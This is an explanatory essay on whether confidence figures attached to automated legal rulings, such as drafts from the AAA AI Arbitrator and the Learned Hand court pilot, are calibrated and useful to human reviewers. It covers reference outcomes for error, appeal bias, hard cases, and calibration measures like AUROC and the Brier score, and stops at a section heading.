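# Confidence coefficients on automated legal decisions: whether they are calibrated and when they help a reviewer

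## Automated rulings, their reviewers and the number attached

A confidence coefficient is a number that a computer system attaches to a legal outcome it has produced, meant to indicate how likely that outcome is to be correct. The outcome is an automated ruling, whether it is a single word such as "eligible" or a full draft judgment with reasons, and even if a person later signs it. The reviewer is the judge, arbitrator or official who can confirm, change or reject the ruling. For example, a reviewer might see a draft that awards a contractor $40,000, with 92% printed beside it.

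The 92% naturally reads as meaning that about eight in a hundred such drafts are wrong. Whether that is right depends on how the system's past rulings turned out. Confidence is the degree of certainty the system attaches to one ruling. The error rate is the share of wrong rulings in a batch. The base rate is the share of cases of a given kind that end a certain way. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. If a system is well calibrated, 90% of the rulings it marks 90% turn out right.

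Suppose a system rules on 1,000 disputes over unpaid invoices. Contractors win 70% of such disputes, which is the base rate. A later check finds that 120 of the rulings were wrong, an error rate of 12%. If the system gave every ruling 95% confidence, a reviewer who trusted that figure would have expected 50 errors. The confidence was too high, because only 88% of the rulings were right.

### Drafting, predicting, sorting

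Software can propose a legal outcome in several ways, and the coefficient has a different job in each.

In a drafting arrangement, the software writes an award or judgment and a person signs it. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), which compares courts in Brazil, China and the United States, describes Brazilian courts that build their own text-generating systems for core judicial work and a Chinese system, Same Type Case Reference, that finds analogous cases and drafts judgments. As long as a reviewer reads every draft, a confidence coefficient can change only how closely the reviewer reads.

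A predictive system predicts how a court or arbitrator would rule, and its predictions are not binding. Judges and their staff already use AI to anticipate outcomes. *All rise for JudgeGPT* (Feiner, 2026), an article in The Verge, cites a review by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen that places this among the riskier uses of AI in courts. Lawyers also want predictions, usually before they file.

In sorting, software decides some files immediately and passes the rest to people. If an agency receives 1,000 claims and its software decides 600 without individual review, the automation rate is 60%. A wrong ruling among those 600 is an escaped error, because no person reviews it. A confidence coefficient would matter most in sorting, because a cut-off on it could determine which claimants get a human decision-maker.

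Long delays make automation attractive to a large agency. At the US Social Security Administration, about 1,500 judges hear disability appeals. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, report that between 2008 and 2019 most claimants waited over a year for an appeal, and nearly 110,000 died before a final decision. Yet the agency's most ambitious AI tool helps adjudicators check draft decisions for roughly 30 quality issues rather than sorting claims. Each flag points to a particular defect that the adjudicator can look for in the draft, which a percentage alone cannot do. Some courts use triage software to bring urgent matters forward, as Ferrari and colleagues note, but this affects when a judge reads the file, not whether the judge reads it.

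### The AI Arbitrator, from filing to award

The best-documented drafting system belongs to the American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit body that administers private dispute resolution. In arbitration, a private decision-maker rules on the dispute instead of a court, and the award usually binds the parties. The association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced on 3 November 2025 that the system was open for two-party construction disputes without live witnesses. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls it the first tool that a major arbitral institution uses to generate awards. A briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, *International Arbitration* (2026), adds that the association developed the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards.

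The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the procedure. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The respondent has ten business days to agree to the process, and if it declines, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. The parties then exchange written submissions, normally at intervals of ten business days. The software and the human arbitrator consider only these submissions.

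Next the software summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries. It also assembles a timeline and a list of the key issues, on which they can comment. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties receive the award that the human arbitrator issues, but not the software's analysis of the issues or the draft award.

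The software selects the human arbitrator from the association's national roster, but the association must replace the arbitrator if a party objects on grounds such as bias. According to Feiner, the arbitrator reads the summaries with the parties' comments, then clicks through screens to confirm or edit each key issue, such as whether there was a valid contract. The software analyses each issue, takes any feedback from the arbitrator and drafts an award with a rationale. The draft can include damages, attorney's fees and a division of the costs. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing.

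According to the association, an experienced arbitrator validates every output for logic, fairness and legal soundness. For this the arbitrator has the submissions, the parties' comments and the draft's citations to the record. The award is due only five business days after the parties' deadline for comments, barring exceptional circumstances. After that, the arbitrator can correct clerical, typographical and calculation errors but cannot revisit the decision. Any misreading of the contract therefore has to be caught before the arbitrator signs, when no one else outside the association has the draft.

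According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 2025), the human arbitrator must detect and correct the deficiency if the AI "gets it wrong". The association's web page also states that the tool makes no case decisions on its own. Under the rules, however, the parties consent to have the AI Arbitrator "make a preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed and finalises. That wording better conveys the reviewer's position, because the reviewer starts from an answer that has already been worked out. In *AI Arbitration*, a post on a Georgetown law blog, Gorer (2026) worries that arbitrators may become reviewers of algorithmic output instead of independent adjudicators.

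### The figures the association publishes

The association reports on its page cost savings of 35 to 45% and resolution 20 to 25% faster than in comparable arbitration without the tool.

Before the launch, the association's president, Bridget McCormack, projected savings of 30 to 50% in cost and 25 to 30% in time, according to LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025). The October 2025 questions and answers then gave savings of 35% or more in cost and 20 to 25% in time, and attributed both to "early testing". They were published three weeks before the system opened, so the percentages cannot have come from disputes that paying parties had brought to it. As of March 2026, the system had not issued its first award, partly because both sides must agree to use it, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a May report by the law firm Quinn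 Emanuel.

Akin Gump and Feiner both report a further projection, that cases will take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a cut of 40 to 50%. A saving of 20 to 25% would leave the same cases at roughly 45 to 60 days. The two figures may measure different parts of the process, but the association does not reconcile them in its published material.

There is much less information on accuracy. The association's rules, product page and questions and answers give no error rate or confidence figure, either for the whole system or for single drafts. The system was certainly tested. Mike Pipkin, a construction arbitrator who joined the testing in 2025, wrote about it for the association's own site in *From Skeptic to Steward*. He describes week after week of feedback on the outputs and the logic of each step, but doesn't say how many outputs were wrong. Akin Gump promised its clients another briefing once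 there is more reliable data on the perceived quality of awards.

The nearest thing to an accuracy claim is a remark, which Feiner attributes to the association, that an arbitrator who might disagree with the AI Arbitrator's judgment is about as likely to disagree with another human arbitrator. The remark gives no rate, so this could mean two disagreements in a hundred or thirty. Even a rate would only describe the system over many cases. Suppose arbitrators reject 15 of every 100 drafts and would reject 15 of every 100 awards by a colleague. An arbitrator reviewing one draft would learn from this that the software is about as good as a colleague, but not whether that draft is among the 15. A confidence coefficient is supposed to supply the missing information about the individual draft, but nothing in the published descriptions of the arbitrator's screens suggests that the AI Arbitrator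 provides one.

### Draft rulings in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles County Superior Court began piloting a similar drafting tool, Learned Hand, in February 2026. The tool is made by a company of the same name and combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that the contract is worth roughly $314,000 and that six judges and their research attorneys use the tool mainly to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, which are a judge's provisional decisions. In Riverside County, seven attorneys are trying it, mostly for research memos and not for tentative rulings.

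Los Angeles judges must review and edit any draft before it becomes a tentative ruling, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*, which relays reporting by the Los Angeles Times. It also describes a feature called Deep Verify, which checks every sentence of a generated order against the sources it cites. This helps catch invented citations but doesn't measure confidence in the ruling, because a draft can pass the check sentence by sentence and still reach the wrong result, for example by omitting the precedent that decides the motion.

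Accounts differ on whether the tool is used on live cases. KFI AM 640 reports that judges now use it to help draft rulings. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that testing uses motions that judges have already decided, although the contract permits live ones. Old motions would be good test material, since each comes with a real decision to compare with the draft. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias but has published no results.

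Neither account mentions a confidence coefficient, so nothing indicates that reviewers see one in the two deployments where their work is most fully described in public. Other courts and agencies may differ. Learned Hand's founder says that court systems in ten states use the product, including the Michigan Supreme Court, and agencies do not always publish what their staff see. But none of these accounts documents a court or agency that shows its reviewers such a number.

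### Risk scores and winning chances

For years, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial have consulted algorithmic risk scores, which resemble confidence coefficients. But a risk score estimates what a person may do, while a coefficient estimates whether a ruling is right, so the two can differ widely. Under a hypothetical rule that releases anyone with less than a 50% chance of reoffending, software would draft "release" for a defendant whose score implies 20%, and might reasonably attach a coefficient of 95%. It would also draft "release" for a defendant at 48%, but a small change in the facts would reverse that ruling, so a sensible coefficient might be 55%.

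Researchers check a risk score by following people after release and counting who reoffends, but they check a coefficient by comparing rulings with a reference outcome, such as a court's decision. Feiner recalls a 2016 ProPublica investigation which found that risk algorithms predicted violent crime poorly and disproportionately rated Black defendants as high risk, even after controls for criminal history and age. Because that finding concerns scores about people, it does not show that coefficients on rulings are badly calibrated. However, a ruling that uses a faulty risk score can be wrong at any level of confidence.

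A lawyer's estimate of winning is closer to a coefficient, and when a case has only two possible outcomes, either figure can be converted into the other. If a contractor's lawyer estimates a 30% chance of winning, a system that assigns the same probability drafts a dismissal and attaches 70%. The lawyer's figure is always the probability that the client wins, while the coefficient is the probability of whichever outcome the system has drafted. If the system always drafts the more likely of two outcomes, the coefficient should therefore not fall below 50%.

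The conversion fails when an outcome has more than one part. Suppose the contractor claims $80,000 and is 90% likely to recover something. The right confidence for a draft that awards exactly $52,000 might be no more than 40%, because another arbitrator could easily allow different deductions for defective work. The two percentages are compatible because recovering something and recovering exactly $52,000 are different events. A lawyer may also estimate the chance of recovery before the other side has filed anything.

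The association sells a separate product for that earlier stage. The American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* is due to open in August 2026 for documents-only commercial and construction cases. A single party uploads material for both sides and receives a structured analysis, citations to the record and a simulated decision, with no human arbitrator involved. The listed outputs do not include a probability of winning. In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator* warned readers not to confuse the simulator, which helps a party plan, with the AI Arbitrator, which leads to an award.

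Awards usually decide more than one issue. A single AI Arbitrator draft may cover liability, damages, attorney's fees and the division of costs, and an arbitrator could accept the finding on liability but strike out the fees. If the draft came with a confidence coefficient of 92%, the arbitrator would need to know which of those decisions it applied to before using it.

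## What counts as an error in a legal ruling

Even a coefficient that applies to a single issue can mean several things. If the 92% on the contractor's draft concerns only liability, it might be the chance that the assigned judge would find liability, that most judges would, that the finding would survive an appeal, or that independent specialists would endorse it. Each of these is a different reference outcome, the standard for scoring an automated ruling as right or wrong. The same draft can have a low probability of error under one and a high probability under another.

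### Four reference outcomes

The easiest reference outcome to obtain is the decision the court gave. A developer takes decided cases, hides the results and counts how often the system reproduces them. But these cases include the court's mistakes, and reproducing a mistake counts as a success. *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (Bex and Prakken, 2021) distinguishes correctly predicting a decision from predicting a correct one.

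Comparing a ruling with the decision most competent judges would give removes the effect of which judge happened to hear the case. The reference outcome is the one a majority of a court's judges would reach if each decided the same file alone. Courts almost never hold such a vote, so someone has to estimate the result.

One test for error is survival on appeal, which counts a ruling as correct unless a higher court sets it aside. Another is expert assessment, in which specialists with no stake in the case read the file and decide whether the ruling is correct.

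Suppose software drafts a finding that a contractor is owed $40,000. Seven of the court's ten judges would agree, but the case goes to one of the other three, who dismisses the claim. The contractor cannot afford to appeal. Two out of three specialists later say that the contractor should have won. The draft is wrong if the standard is the court's decision, but right if it is the majority view of the judges or the specialists. Survival on appeal can't be the standard here, because no court issued the draft and nobody could appeal it. Before the court assigned a judge, the best confidence coefficient was 70% for matching the court's decision and close to 100% for matching the majority of judges.

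| Reference outcome | Meaning of a 90% coefficient | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision the court gave | 90 in 100 such drafts match the recorded decision | Includes the court's mistakes and the luck of assignment |
| Decision most competent judges would give | 90 in 100 match the majority view | Relies on an estimate of a vote that never took place |
| Survival on appeal | 90 in 100 would stand if issued | Many losing parties never appeal |
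| Expert assessment | Experts would call 90 in 100 correct | Depends on who the experts are and what they count as an error |

The law professor Eugene Volokh has proposed that a panel of experts, such as retired judges, compare how persuasive machine and human opinions are. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, objects that an opinion can be persuasive and wrong. Suppose a park bans vehicles and a father is cited for pushing a stroller through it. A skilful opinion might convince a reader that the case is closer than it looked, but the reader might still think the citation was wrong. Hasday also doubts that people would agree on who the experts are.

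Experts need a definition of error as well. At the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, internal reviewers used to count flaws in a decision's format as errors. GAO (2002), the audit office of the US Congress, calculated that the Board's accuracy for fiscal 2001 would have been 92% instead of 87% if those flaws had not been counted.

### From test results to a new case

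Most tests use recorded decisions, but a judge is more likely to want to know what colleagues would do with the case at hand. Bex and Prakken ask when recorded decisions can be used to estimate this. They define a decision probability as the chance that an arbitrary competent and rational judge assigned to a case would take decision X, given that the algorithm predicts X. A natural estimate is the algorithm's precision, the share of its predictions of X that were correct in the test set. If it predicted that the claimant would win 200 times and the claimant won 160 of those cases, its precision is 80%.

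Carrying that 80% over to future cases as a group requires at least three assumptions:

- Judges continue to decide on the same grounds.
- The mix of case types stays the same.
- The algorithm made its test predictions for the right reasons, and not because of accidental features of the data.

Even then, the 80% describes a batch of cases. Applying it to one case also requires assuming that the cases differ in no relevant way except their predicted and actual outcomes. Balls in an urn may differ only in colour, but a judge who has read the file knows much more about the case than its predicted outcome. Bex and Prakken imagine an urn with 80 red balls and 20 blue ones. Someone drawing from the top should expect red with 80% probability, until they learn that the blue balls are on top because the red ones went in first and nobody shook the urn.

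Legal cases can similarly be grouped by difficulty. Suppose an algorithm predicts the outcomes of 1,000 cases and is always right in the 800 clear ones, but right only half the time in the 200 hard ones. Its overall precision is 90%, but a judge who recognises a case as hard should put the chance that the prediction is right at 50%. The judge has to think through the particulars of a case to recognise that it is hard, and Bex and Prakken argue that the judge can then just as well ignore the prediction. They conclude that only an algorithm's legal explanations should matter to judges, and that judges should not use predictors that lack them.

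Bex and Prakken consider two technical remedies. A developer could measure precision separately for each type of case, but collections of legal cases are often too small to give reliable figures for narrow types. The algorithm could instead calculate a probability for the single case from its features, which is how a confidence coefficient is supposed to work. They object that this probability need not have any relation to how often the predictions are correct.

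That is true, but a test can show whether the relation holds. If rulings marked 50% are right half the time and rulings marked 99% almost always are, the coefficient already separates many hard cases from clear ones. A reviewer who has read the file may still know something relevant that the system missed. An agency that sorts claims before anyone reads them has no such knowledge, so the argument is weaker there.

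### Why reversals mislead

Appeals seem to offer an independent check on whether a ruling is sound, but only for the rulings that losing parties choose to appeal. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 rulings are wrong. Losing parties appeal 25% of the wrong rulings and 5% of the right ones, and the appeal court makes no mistakes.

| | Rulings | Appeals | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 80 | 20 | 20 |
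| Right | 920 | 46 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 66 | 20 |

The true error rate is 8%. Reversals amount to 2% of all rulings, a quarter of the error rate, and 30% of appeals, nearly four times the error rate. Both figures can also change while the quality of the rulings stays the same. If new legal aid allowed losing parties to appeal half of the wrong rulings, there would be 40 reversals, or 4% of rulings and 47% of appeals.

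Hasday nevertheless defends agreement with a higher court as a way to compare human and machine judges, because a judicial hierarchy is based on the assumption that higher courts decide more accurately. He recognises that the rulings higher courts review are a selected sample. The US Supreme Court, for instance, reviews only about 0.1% of federal appeal court decisions. He therefore proposes that a higher court review randomly chosen rulings. He also requires cases to be assigned to human and machine judges at random, which would make their caseloads comparable. Random review would still be needed, because losing parties might be more willing to appeal against a machine.

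Two measures of error at the Board of Veterans' Appeals give very different results. According to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), Board attorneys check a random sample of draft decisions each month and count only errors they consider "undebatable". Using this method, the Board estimated its accuracy at 87.5% for cases under its newer appeals procedure in fiscal 2021. But over three fiscal years, the court above the Board sent back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed.

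Part of the gap arises because only dissatisfied veterans appeal, but the definition of error probably explains more of it. The court often sent decisions back because the Board had not explained its findings adequately, and the Board might then deny the claim again with better reasons. The developer of a system that drafts both a result and its reasons therefore has to decide whether a sound result with poor reasons counts as correct.

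The Board reported 94% accuracy for 2018, a year in which its output rose by 62%. Stanford researchers reject the accuracy figure in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*. Stanford Law School's *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* describes how they tested the Board's review programme, in which experienced attorneys did an extra check on a randomly selected 5% of cases before the decisions went out. If those attorneys had been removing the errors that mattered to the court, the court should have sent back fewer of the checked decisions. But the rates of appeal and remand were indistinguishable from those for the other cases.

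### A 4 to 3 decision and an overruled precedent

Suppose software drafts a ruling for the claimant, and a seven-judge court then finds for the claimant by four votes to three. The draft is right when judged against the court's decision, just as it would be if the vote had been unanimous. But a judge picked at random from the seven would agree with it only 57% of the time.

If those seven are the whole court, the majority of competent judges also favours the claimant. If they are a panel from a much larger bench, their vote is a small sample. Assuming every possible division of that bench was equally likely before the vote, the chance that its majority favours the claimant is about 64%. Expert assessment is similarly uncertain. If each of three experts independently had a four-in-seven chance of siding with the claimant, a majority of them would endorse the draft about 61% of the time.

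A further appeal might reverse the ruling, unless it came from the highest court. Hasday quotes Justice Robert Jackson's remark about the US Supreme Court: "we are infallible only because we are final." If survival on appeal is the test, every ruling of a top court therefore counts as correct. The right coefficient for this draft could be anything from 57% to 100%, depending on the reference outcome. A test on split votes can avoid some of the difficulty by scoring the system against how the judges divided.

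Suppose a federal appeals court rejects a claim because a Supreme Court precedent squarely requires it to, and the Supreme Court later overrules that precedent. In *Rodriguez de Quijas* (1989), the Supreme Court told lower courts to follow a precedent that directly controls a case and to leave overruling to the Supreme Court. The rejection was therefore correct when the appeals court made it. It matches the recorded decision, and most competent judges would have agreed with it then, though they would decide differently now. Experts judging the ruling would need to be told which date's law to apply.

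If survival on appeal is the test, a ruling that followed precedent counts as an error when the Supreme Court overrules that precedent in the same case, but as right when the Court does so in another case after the ruling has become final. Hasday would exclude cases in which the higher court expressly overrules a precedent, since they are few and easy to identify. He would keep cases in which critics say the higher court ignored a precedent, because that court decides whether a precedent applies.

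For the other reference outcomes, the developer can score each ruling by the law in force when the court made it. This keeps the scores on old cases fair but doesn't make the system's confidence reliable on new ones. After the law changes, a system that learned the old rule could still attach 95% confidence to the old result, even though judges would no longer be deciding on the same grounds.

### The objection that hard cases have no right answer

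Some lawyers would say of the 4 to 3 case that neither side was right. Their objection to putting an error probability on such a ruling has the following steps:

1. An error probability is the chance that a ruling departs from the right outcome.
2. It therefore exists only where there is a right outcome.
3. In hard cases the law does not settle the matter, so there is no right outcome.
4. Hard cases therefore have no error probability, and a coefficient on one measures nothing.

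For a similar reason, Volokh proposed judging opinions by their persuasiveness. Hasday reports that Volokh considers law too indeterminate for anyone to establish whether a decision is accurate. This objection does not apply to easy cases, and there may be many of them. In *The Uncertain Judge*, Cox (2023) notes "surprisingly pervasive agreement about the law". But a reviewer would most want to know the chance of error in hard cases.

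One could reply by rejecting the definition in the first step and defining error as a departure from what most qualified judges would decide. The chance of such a departure has a value however hard the case is. Hasday offers the Condorcet jury theorem as a reason to think that the majority also tends to be correct. Under the theorem, if voters independently choose between two answers and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of seven 71%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

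Hasday sets four conditions for applying the theorem to a machine that follows the majority. The decision must be binary, there must be a defined set of equally qualified judges, they must decide independently, and each must be equally likely to get the case. He thinks a motion to dismiss in a US district court meets all four.

Counting each judge's more likely vote can produce a ruling that the majority would probably reject. In Hasday's example, judges A and B each have a two-in-three chance of granting a motion, while judge C is certain to deny it. Counting likely votes gives two to one for granting. However, a randomly assigned judge has only a four-in-nine chance of granting the motion. If A and B decide independently, the chance that both grant it and outvote C is also four in nine.

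The theorem fits appeal courts less well, as Hasday accepts. A three-judge panel may not reflect the full court, judges who sit together may influence one another, and the main issue is often how broadly a precedent should apply.

A more basic problem is that the theorem assumes one of the two answers is correct, which is the point in dispute. And if judges do worse than chance on some kind of case, the theorem implies that a larger majority is more likely to be wrong. Without the theorem, researchers can still use the majority standard to estimate an error probability, but it is a probability of disagreement among judges.

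Cox approaches hard cases from the position of a judge who is unsure what to do. She assumes that people speak coherently when they say a judge should have decided otherwise, that a conscientious judge aims to decide as she ought, that judges are rational or ought to be, and that at least one theory of how to judge is correct. A judge who knows all the facts and the law may still doubt which theory is correct, which Cox calls normative uncertainty. The error probability of a ruling is then the judge's total credence, or degree of belief, in the theories that would make the ruling wrong.

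In an example from Cox's *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026), Turner takes control of a runaway self-driving car to save people in a busy intersection and hits a cyclist named Primo. Under one theory, Turner has a complete defence because she acted to protect the public. Under the other, Primo can recover damages because Turner used him as a means to save others. The judge gives each theory a credence of 0.5, so either ruling has a 50% chance of being wrong. Each theory gives an obvious answer. The case is hard only because the judge does not know which theory is correct, and it can still have a right answer.

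This does not prove that every hard case has a right answer, and Cox takes no side on whether law is sometimes indeterminate. But her definition of "judicially right" includes anything a judge is permitted to do, which weakens the last step of the objection. Suppose a judge has a credence of 0.5 in a theory that requires a win for the claimant, 0.3 in one that requires a win for the defendant, and 0.2 in one that permits either. A ruling for the claimant has an error probability of 30%, and a ruling for the defendant 50%. These add up to 80% rather than 100% because neither ruling is an error if the law permits both. Indeterminacy in the law can therefore lower the error probability without making it meaningless.

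Cox also argues that the ruling least likely to be wrong may not be the best one. Suppose a judge has 90% credence in a theory under which ruling for the plaintiff is a minor mistake, and 10% in a theory under which ruling for the defendant is a huge one. If the minor mistake has a severity of 1 and the huge one 20, ruling for the plaintiff has an expected severity of 0.9 and ruling for the defendant 2, so the judge may rationally rule for the plaintiff even though that ruling is probably wrong. Cox warns, however, that there may be no common scale for comparing mistakes across theories, which leaves such calculations open to dispute.

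Credences are also hard to check. Researchers can look up a court's decision or ask a group of judges to vote, but nobody later finds out which theory of judging was correct. Cox therefore sees little comfort in the promise of a "well-calibrated" machine decision when people are unsure what a better decision would be. *Inescapable Uncertainty and the Judicial Role* (Jiménez, 2022) suggests that institutions and shared practices may reduce the number of theories open to a judge. Even so, a vote among judges would not show how unsure each of them was, because ten judges could split seven to three with every one of them certain.

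### Proof of the facts and confidence in the ruling

A ruling can be legally correct even when it is wrong about the facts. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Suppose a contractor sues for payment, and the evidence makes it 55% likely that the contractor finished the job. The court should allow the claim. If the court has weighed the evidence accurately, about 45 of every 100 defendants in such cases will pay for work that was not finished, but none of those rulings is a legal error.

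If the evidence makes a claim 55% likely to be true, the coefficient on a ruling for the claimant could reasonably be 85%, provided most judges would also put the likelihood above 50%. A reviewer who saw a coefficient of 55% instead might think a sound ruling was little better than a guess. The coefficient should fall when the evidence is very close to the threshold, because one judge may put the likelihood at 51% and another at 49%. The likelihood of the facts and the confidence in the ruling can differ even more in a criminal case. If a court convicts only when guilt is at least 95% likely, it should acquit a defendant who is 80% likely to be guilty, and a system could be very confident in that acquittal.

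Researchers could also score findings against what actually happened. Hasday suggests using trial transcripts from cases in which later evidence, such as DNA, confirmed or contradicted the original finding. This would test fact-finding, but a court that correctly applied the standard of proof to the evidence before it could still fail.

Casey and Niblett, in *Problems with Probability*, make a related distinction between predicting facts and predicting legal outcomes. In their example, a cyclist swerves to avoid a speeding car and sues a delivery company. Software reads a blurred licence plate and gives an 80% chance that the car belonged to one of the company's drivers. The car either belonged to one of them or did not, so the court can apply the usual civil standard and treat the fact as established.

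Always choosing the likelier answer also keeps factual errors down. If 80 of 100 balls in an urn are black, guessing black every time produces 20 errors. Guessing black 80 times and white 20 times produces 32 on average. (Casey and Niblett give 28, but their own figures of 64 and 4 correct guesses add up to 68, which leaves 32 errors.)

Suppose instead that everyone accepts who was driving, and the company's liability depends on whether he was its employee. Software compares the case with past judgments and predicts an 80% chance that a court would call him an employee. Casey and Niblett take this to mean that courts would do so in 80 of 100 such cases. If courts turned every prediction above 50% into a finding of liability, companies would lose all 100 cases, including 20 they would otherwise have won. In their view, no underlying fact makes those 20 results mistakes, because the software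 only predicts what courts would do.

Whether the change removes errors or creates them depends on why the courts differed. Casey and Niblett mention two possible causes: differences between judges and features of the cases that are missing from the model. Either could produce the 80% coefficient. If the 100 cases are identical and eight in ten judges would find employment, the uniform result matches the majority view in every case. But if 20 of the drivers owned their cars and set their own hours, most judges might rightly have treated them as contractors, and the uniform result would be wrong in those 20 cases.

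The rule would also change settlement amounts. Today, parties who agree that a $1 million claim has an 80% chance of success might settle for about $800,000. If the court automatically allowed every claim above 50%, the same claim would be worth close to $1 million, and a claim with a 20% chance would be worth nothing. Claims at 49% and 51%, which now settle for similar amounts, would differ by almost $1 million. Litigants would have good reason to fight over which prediction model the court should use.

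Casey and Niblett discuss other ways to turn a probability into a decision. A court could award damages in proportion to the probability, so that an 80% chance of winning $1 million yields $800,000. Settlements would stay close to their present level, but a defendant with only a 2% chance of losing would always pay something. Alternatively, the court could randomly select 80 of every 100 defendants who have an 80% chance of losing and find them liable. This would also preserve settlement values, but statistically identical parties would get opposite results.

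The remaining option is to automate only the easy cases, for example by rejecting liability when its predicted probability is below 5%, finding it above 95%, and sending the rest to a judge. Casey and Niblett think this would not disrupt settlements too much, because judges would still decide close cases. But widening the automatic bands to save more time would bring back the problems of the 50% rule. Some automated results would still differ from a judge's decision. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, a 95% cut-off should keep these to fewer than five in every 100 automatic findings of liability.

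## What calibration means and what it leaves out

Whether a 95% cut-off can be trusted depends on calibration, which has an exact definition. Choose a reference outcome, let Y be 1 when a ruling is right by that standard and 0 when it is wrong, and let c be the ruling's confidence coefficient. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of ways to measure how sure AI systems are, give the usual definition. A system is calibrated if

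Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, for every value p that it uses.

If a system's confidence coefficients are calibrated, 70% of the rulings it marks 70% are right, and the same holds at 85%, 99% and any other value it attaches.

Calibration has to hold for every value because a system can be right on average and still report the wrong confidence for each ruling. Suppose it marks 500 rulings 99% and another 500 rulings 81%, and 450 in each batch are right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 90%, but the 99% is too high and the 81% is too low. The statistician Philip Dawid calls a match between the two averages overall calibration. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), he treats it as a minimal sanity check: a forecaster who fails it is doing something wrong, but one who passes may still have little skill.

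### Three systems with the same 100 errors

Suppose three systems produce the same 1,000 draft rulings, of which 100 are wrong. They differ only in the coefficients they attach.

| System | Coefficient | Rulings | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| B | 98% | 800 | 784 | 16 | 98% |
| B | 58% | 200 | 116 | 84 | 58% |
| C | 99% | 800 | 784 | 16 | 98% |
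| C | 90% | 200 | 116 | 84 | 58% |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B helps a reviewer who has time to read 200 drafts choose which ones to read. A gives all 1,000 drafts the same coefficient, which accurately reflects the error rate of the whole batch, and a random 200 would contain about 20 of the errors. With B, the reviewer can read the 200 drafts marked 58% and find 84. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the general point that two models that are right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one of them flags its likely errors. Calibration alone does not guarantee such flags, as A shows.

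C sorts the drafts exactly as B does, so a reviewer who reads the 200 with the lower coefficient again finds 84 errors. But C's coefficients are too high. Anyone who took them literally would expect 20 errors among those 200 drafts and 8 among the other 800, and might decide that a draft marked 90% could go out unread.

B and C both have separation, meaning that right rulings tend to get higher coefficients than wrong ones. The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right ruling has a higher coefficient than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for A, which is no better than chance, and about 0.86 for both B and C. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the coefficients, it can't be used to detect that C's are inflated.

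C is also easy to repair. Once someone has checked enough of its rulings, they can replace 99% with 98% and 90% with 58%, which turns C into B. Relabelling can't turn A into B, because A gives every draft the same confidence coefficient.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score combines calibration and separation in one number. It is the average, across rulings, of the squared difference between the coefficient and the outcome, coded as 1 if the ruling was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

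Each of A's 900 right rulings contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of its 100 wrong ones contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 9 + 81 = 90, and dividing by the 1,000 rulings gives a score of 0.090. For B, the 800 drafts marked 98% contribute 15.68 and the 200 marked 58% contribute 48.72, so the score is 0.0644. C scores 0.0850.

Overstating confidence makes this score worse. On the 200 doubtful drafts, B's 58% scores an average of 0.244 per ruling, and C's 90% scores a worse 0.346. In a batch where 58% of rulings are right, no single confidence figure scores better than 58%. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

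Lin and colleagues describe a way of splitting the score that Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = calibration term − separation term + base-rate term.

- The calibration term is the average squared gap between each coefficient and the share of rulings with that coefficient that are right. For A and B it is zero.
- The separation term is the average squared gap between that share and the share right overall. For B it is 0.8 × (0.98 − 0.90)² + 0.2 × (0.58 − 0.90)² = 0.0256.
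- The base-rate term is the share of right rulings multiplied by the share of wrong ones, here 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. It is the same for all three systems because they produced the same drafts.

| System | Calibration term | Separation term | Base-rate term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| B | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.0900 | 0.0644 |
| C | 0.0206 | 0.0256 | 0.0900 | 0.0850 |

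C is miscalibrated but scores slightly better than A, which is perfectly calibrated. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, is zero for A and 0.072 for C, so it ranks A first. Both rankings are valid, since A is more useful to an official forecasting how many appeals to expect, while a reviewer choosing which drafts to read should get more from C.

The base-rate term makes it risky to compare Brier scores across different sets of cases. On a set where 99% of drafts are right, a system that gave every draft 99% confidence would score 0.0099, far better than B, without distinguishing right drafts from wrong ones.

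### Groups hidden inside an average

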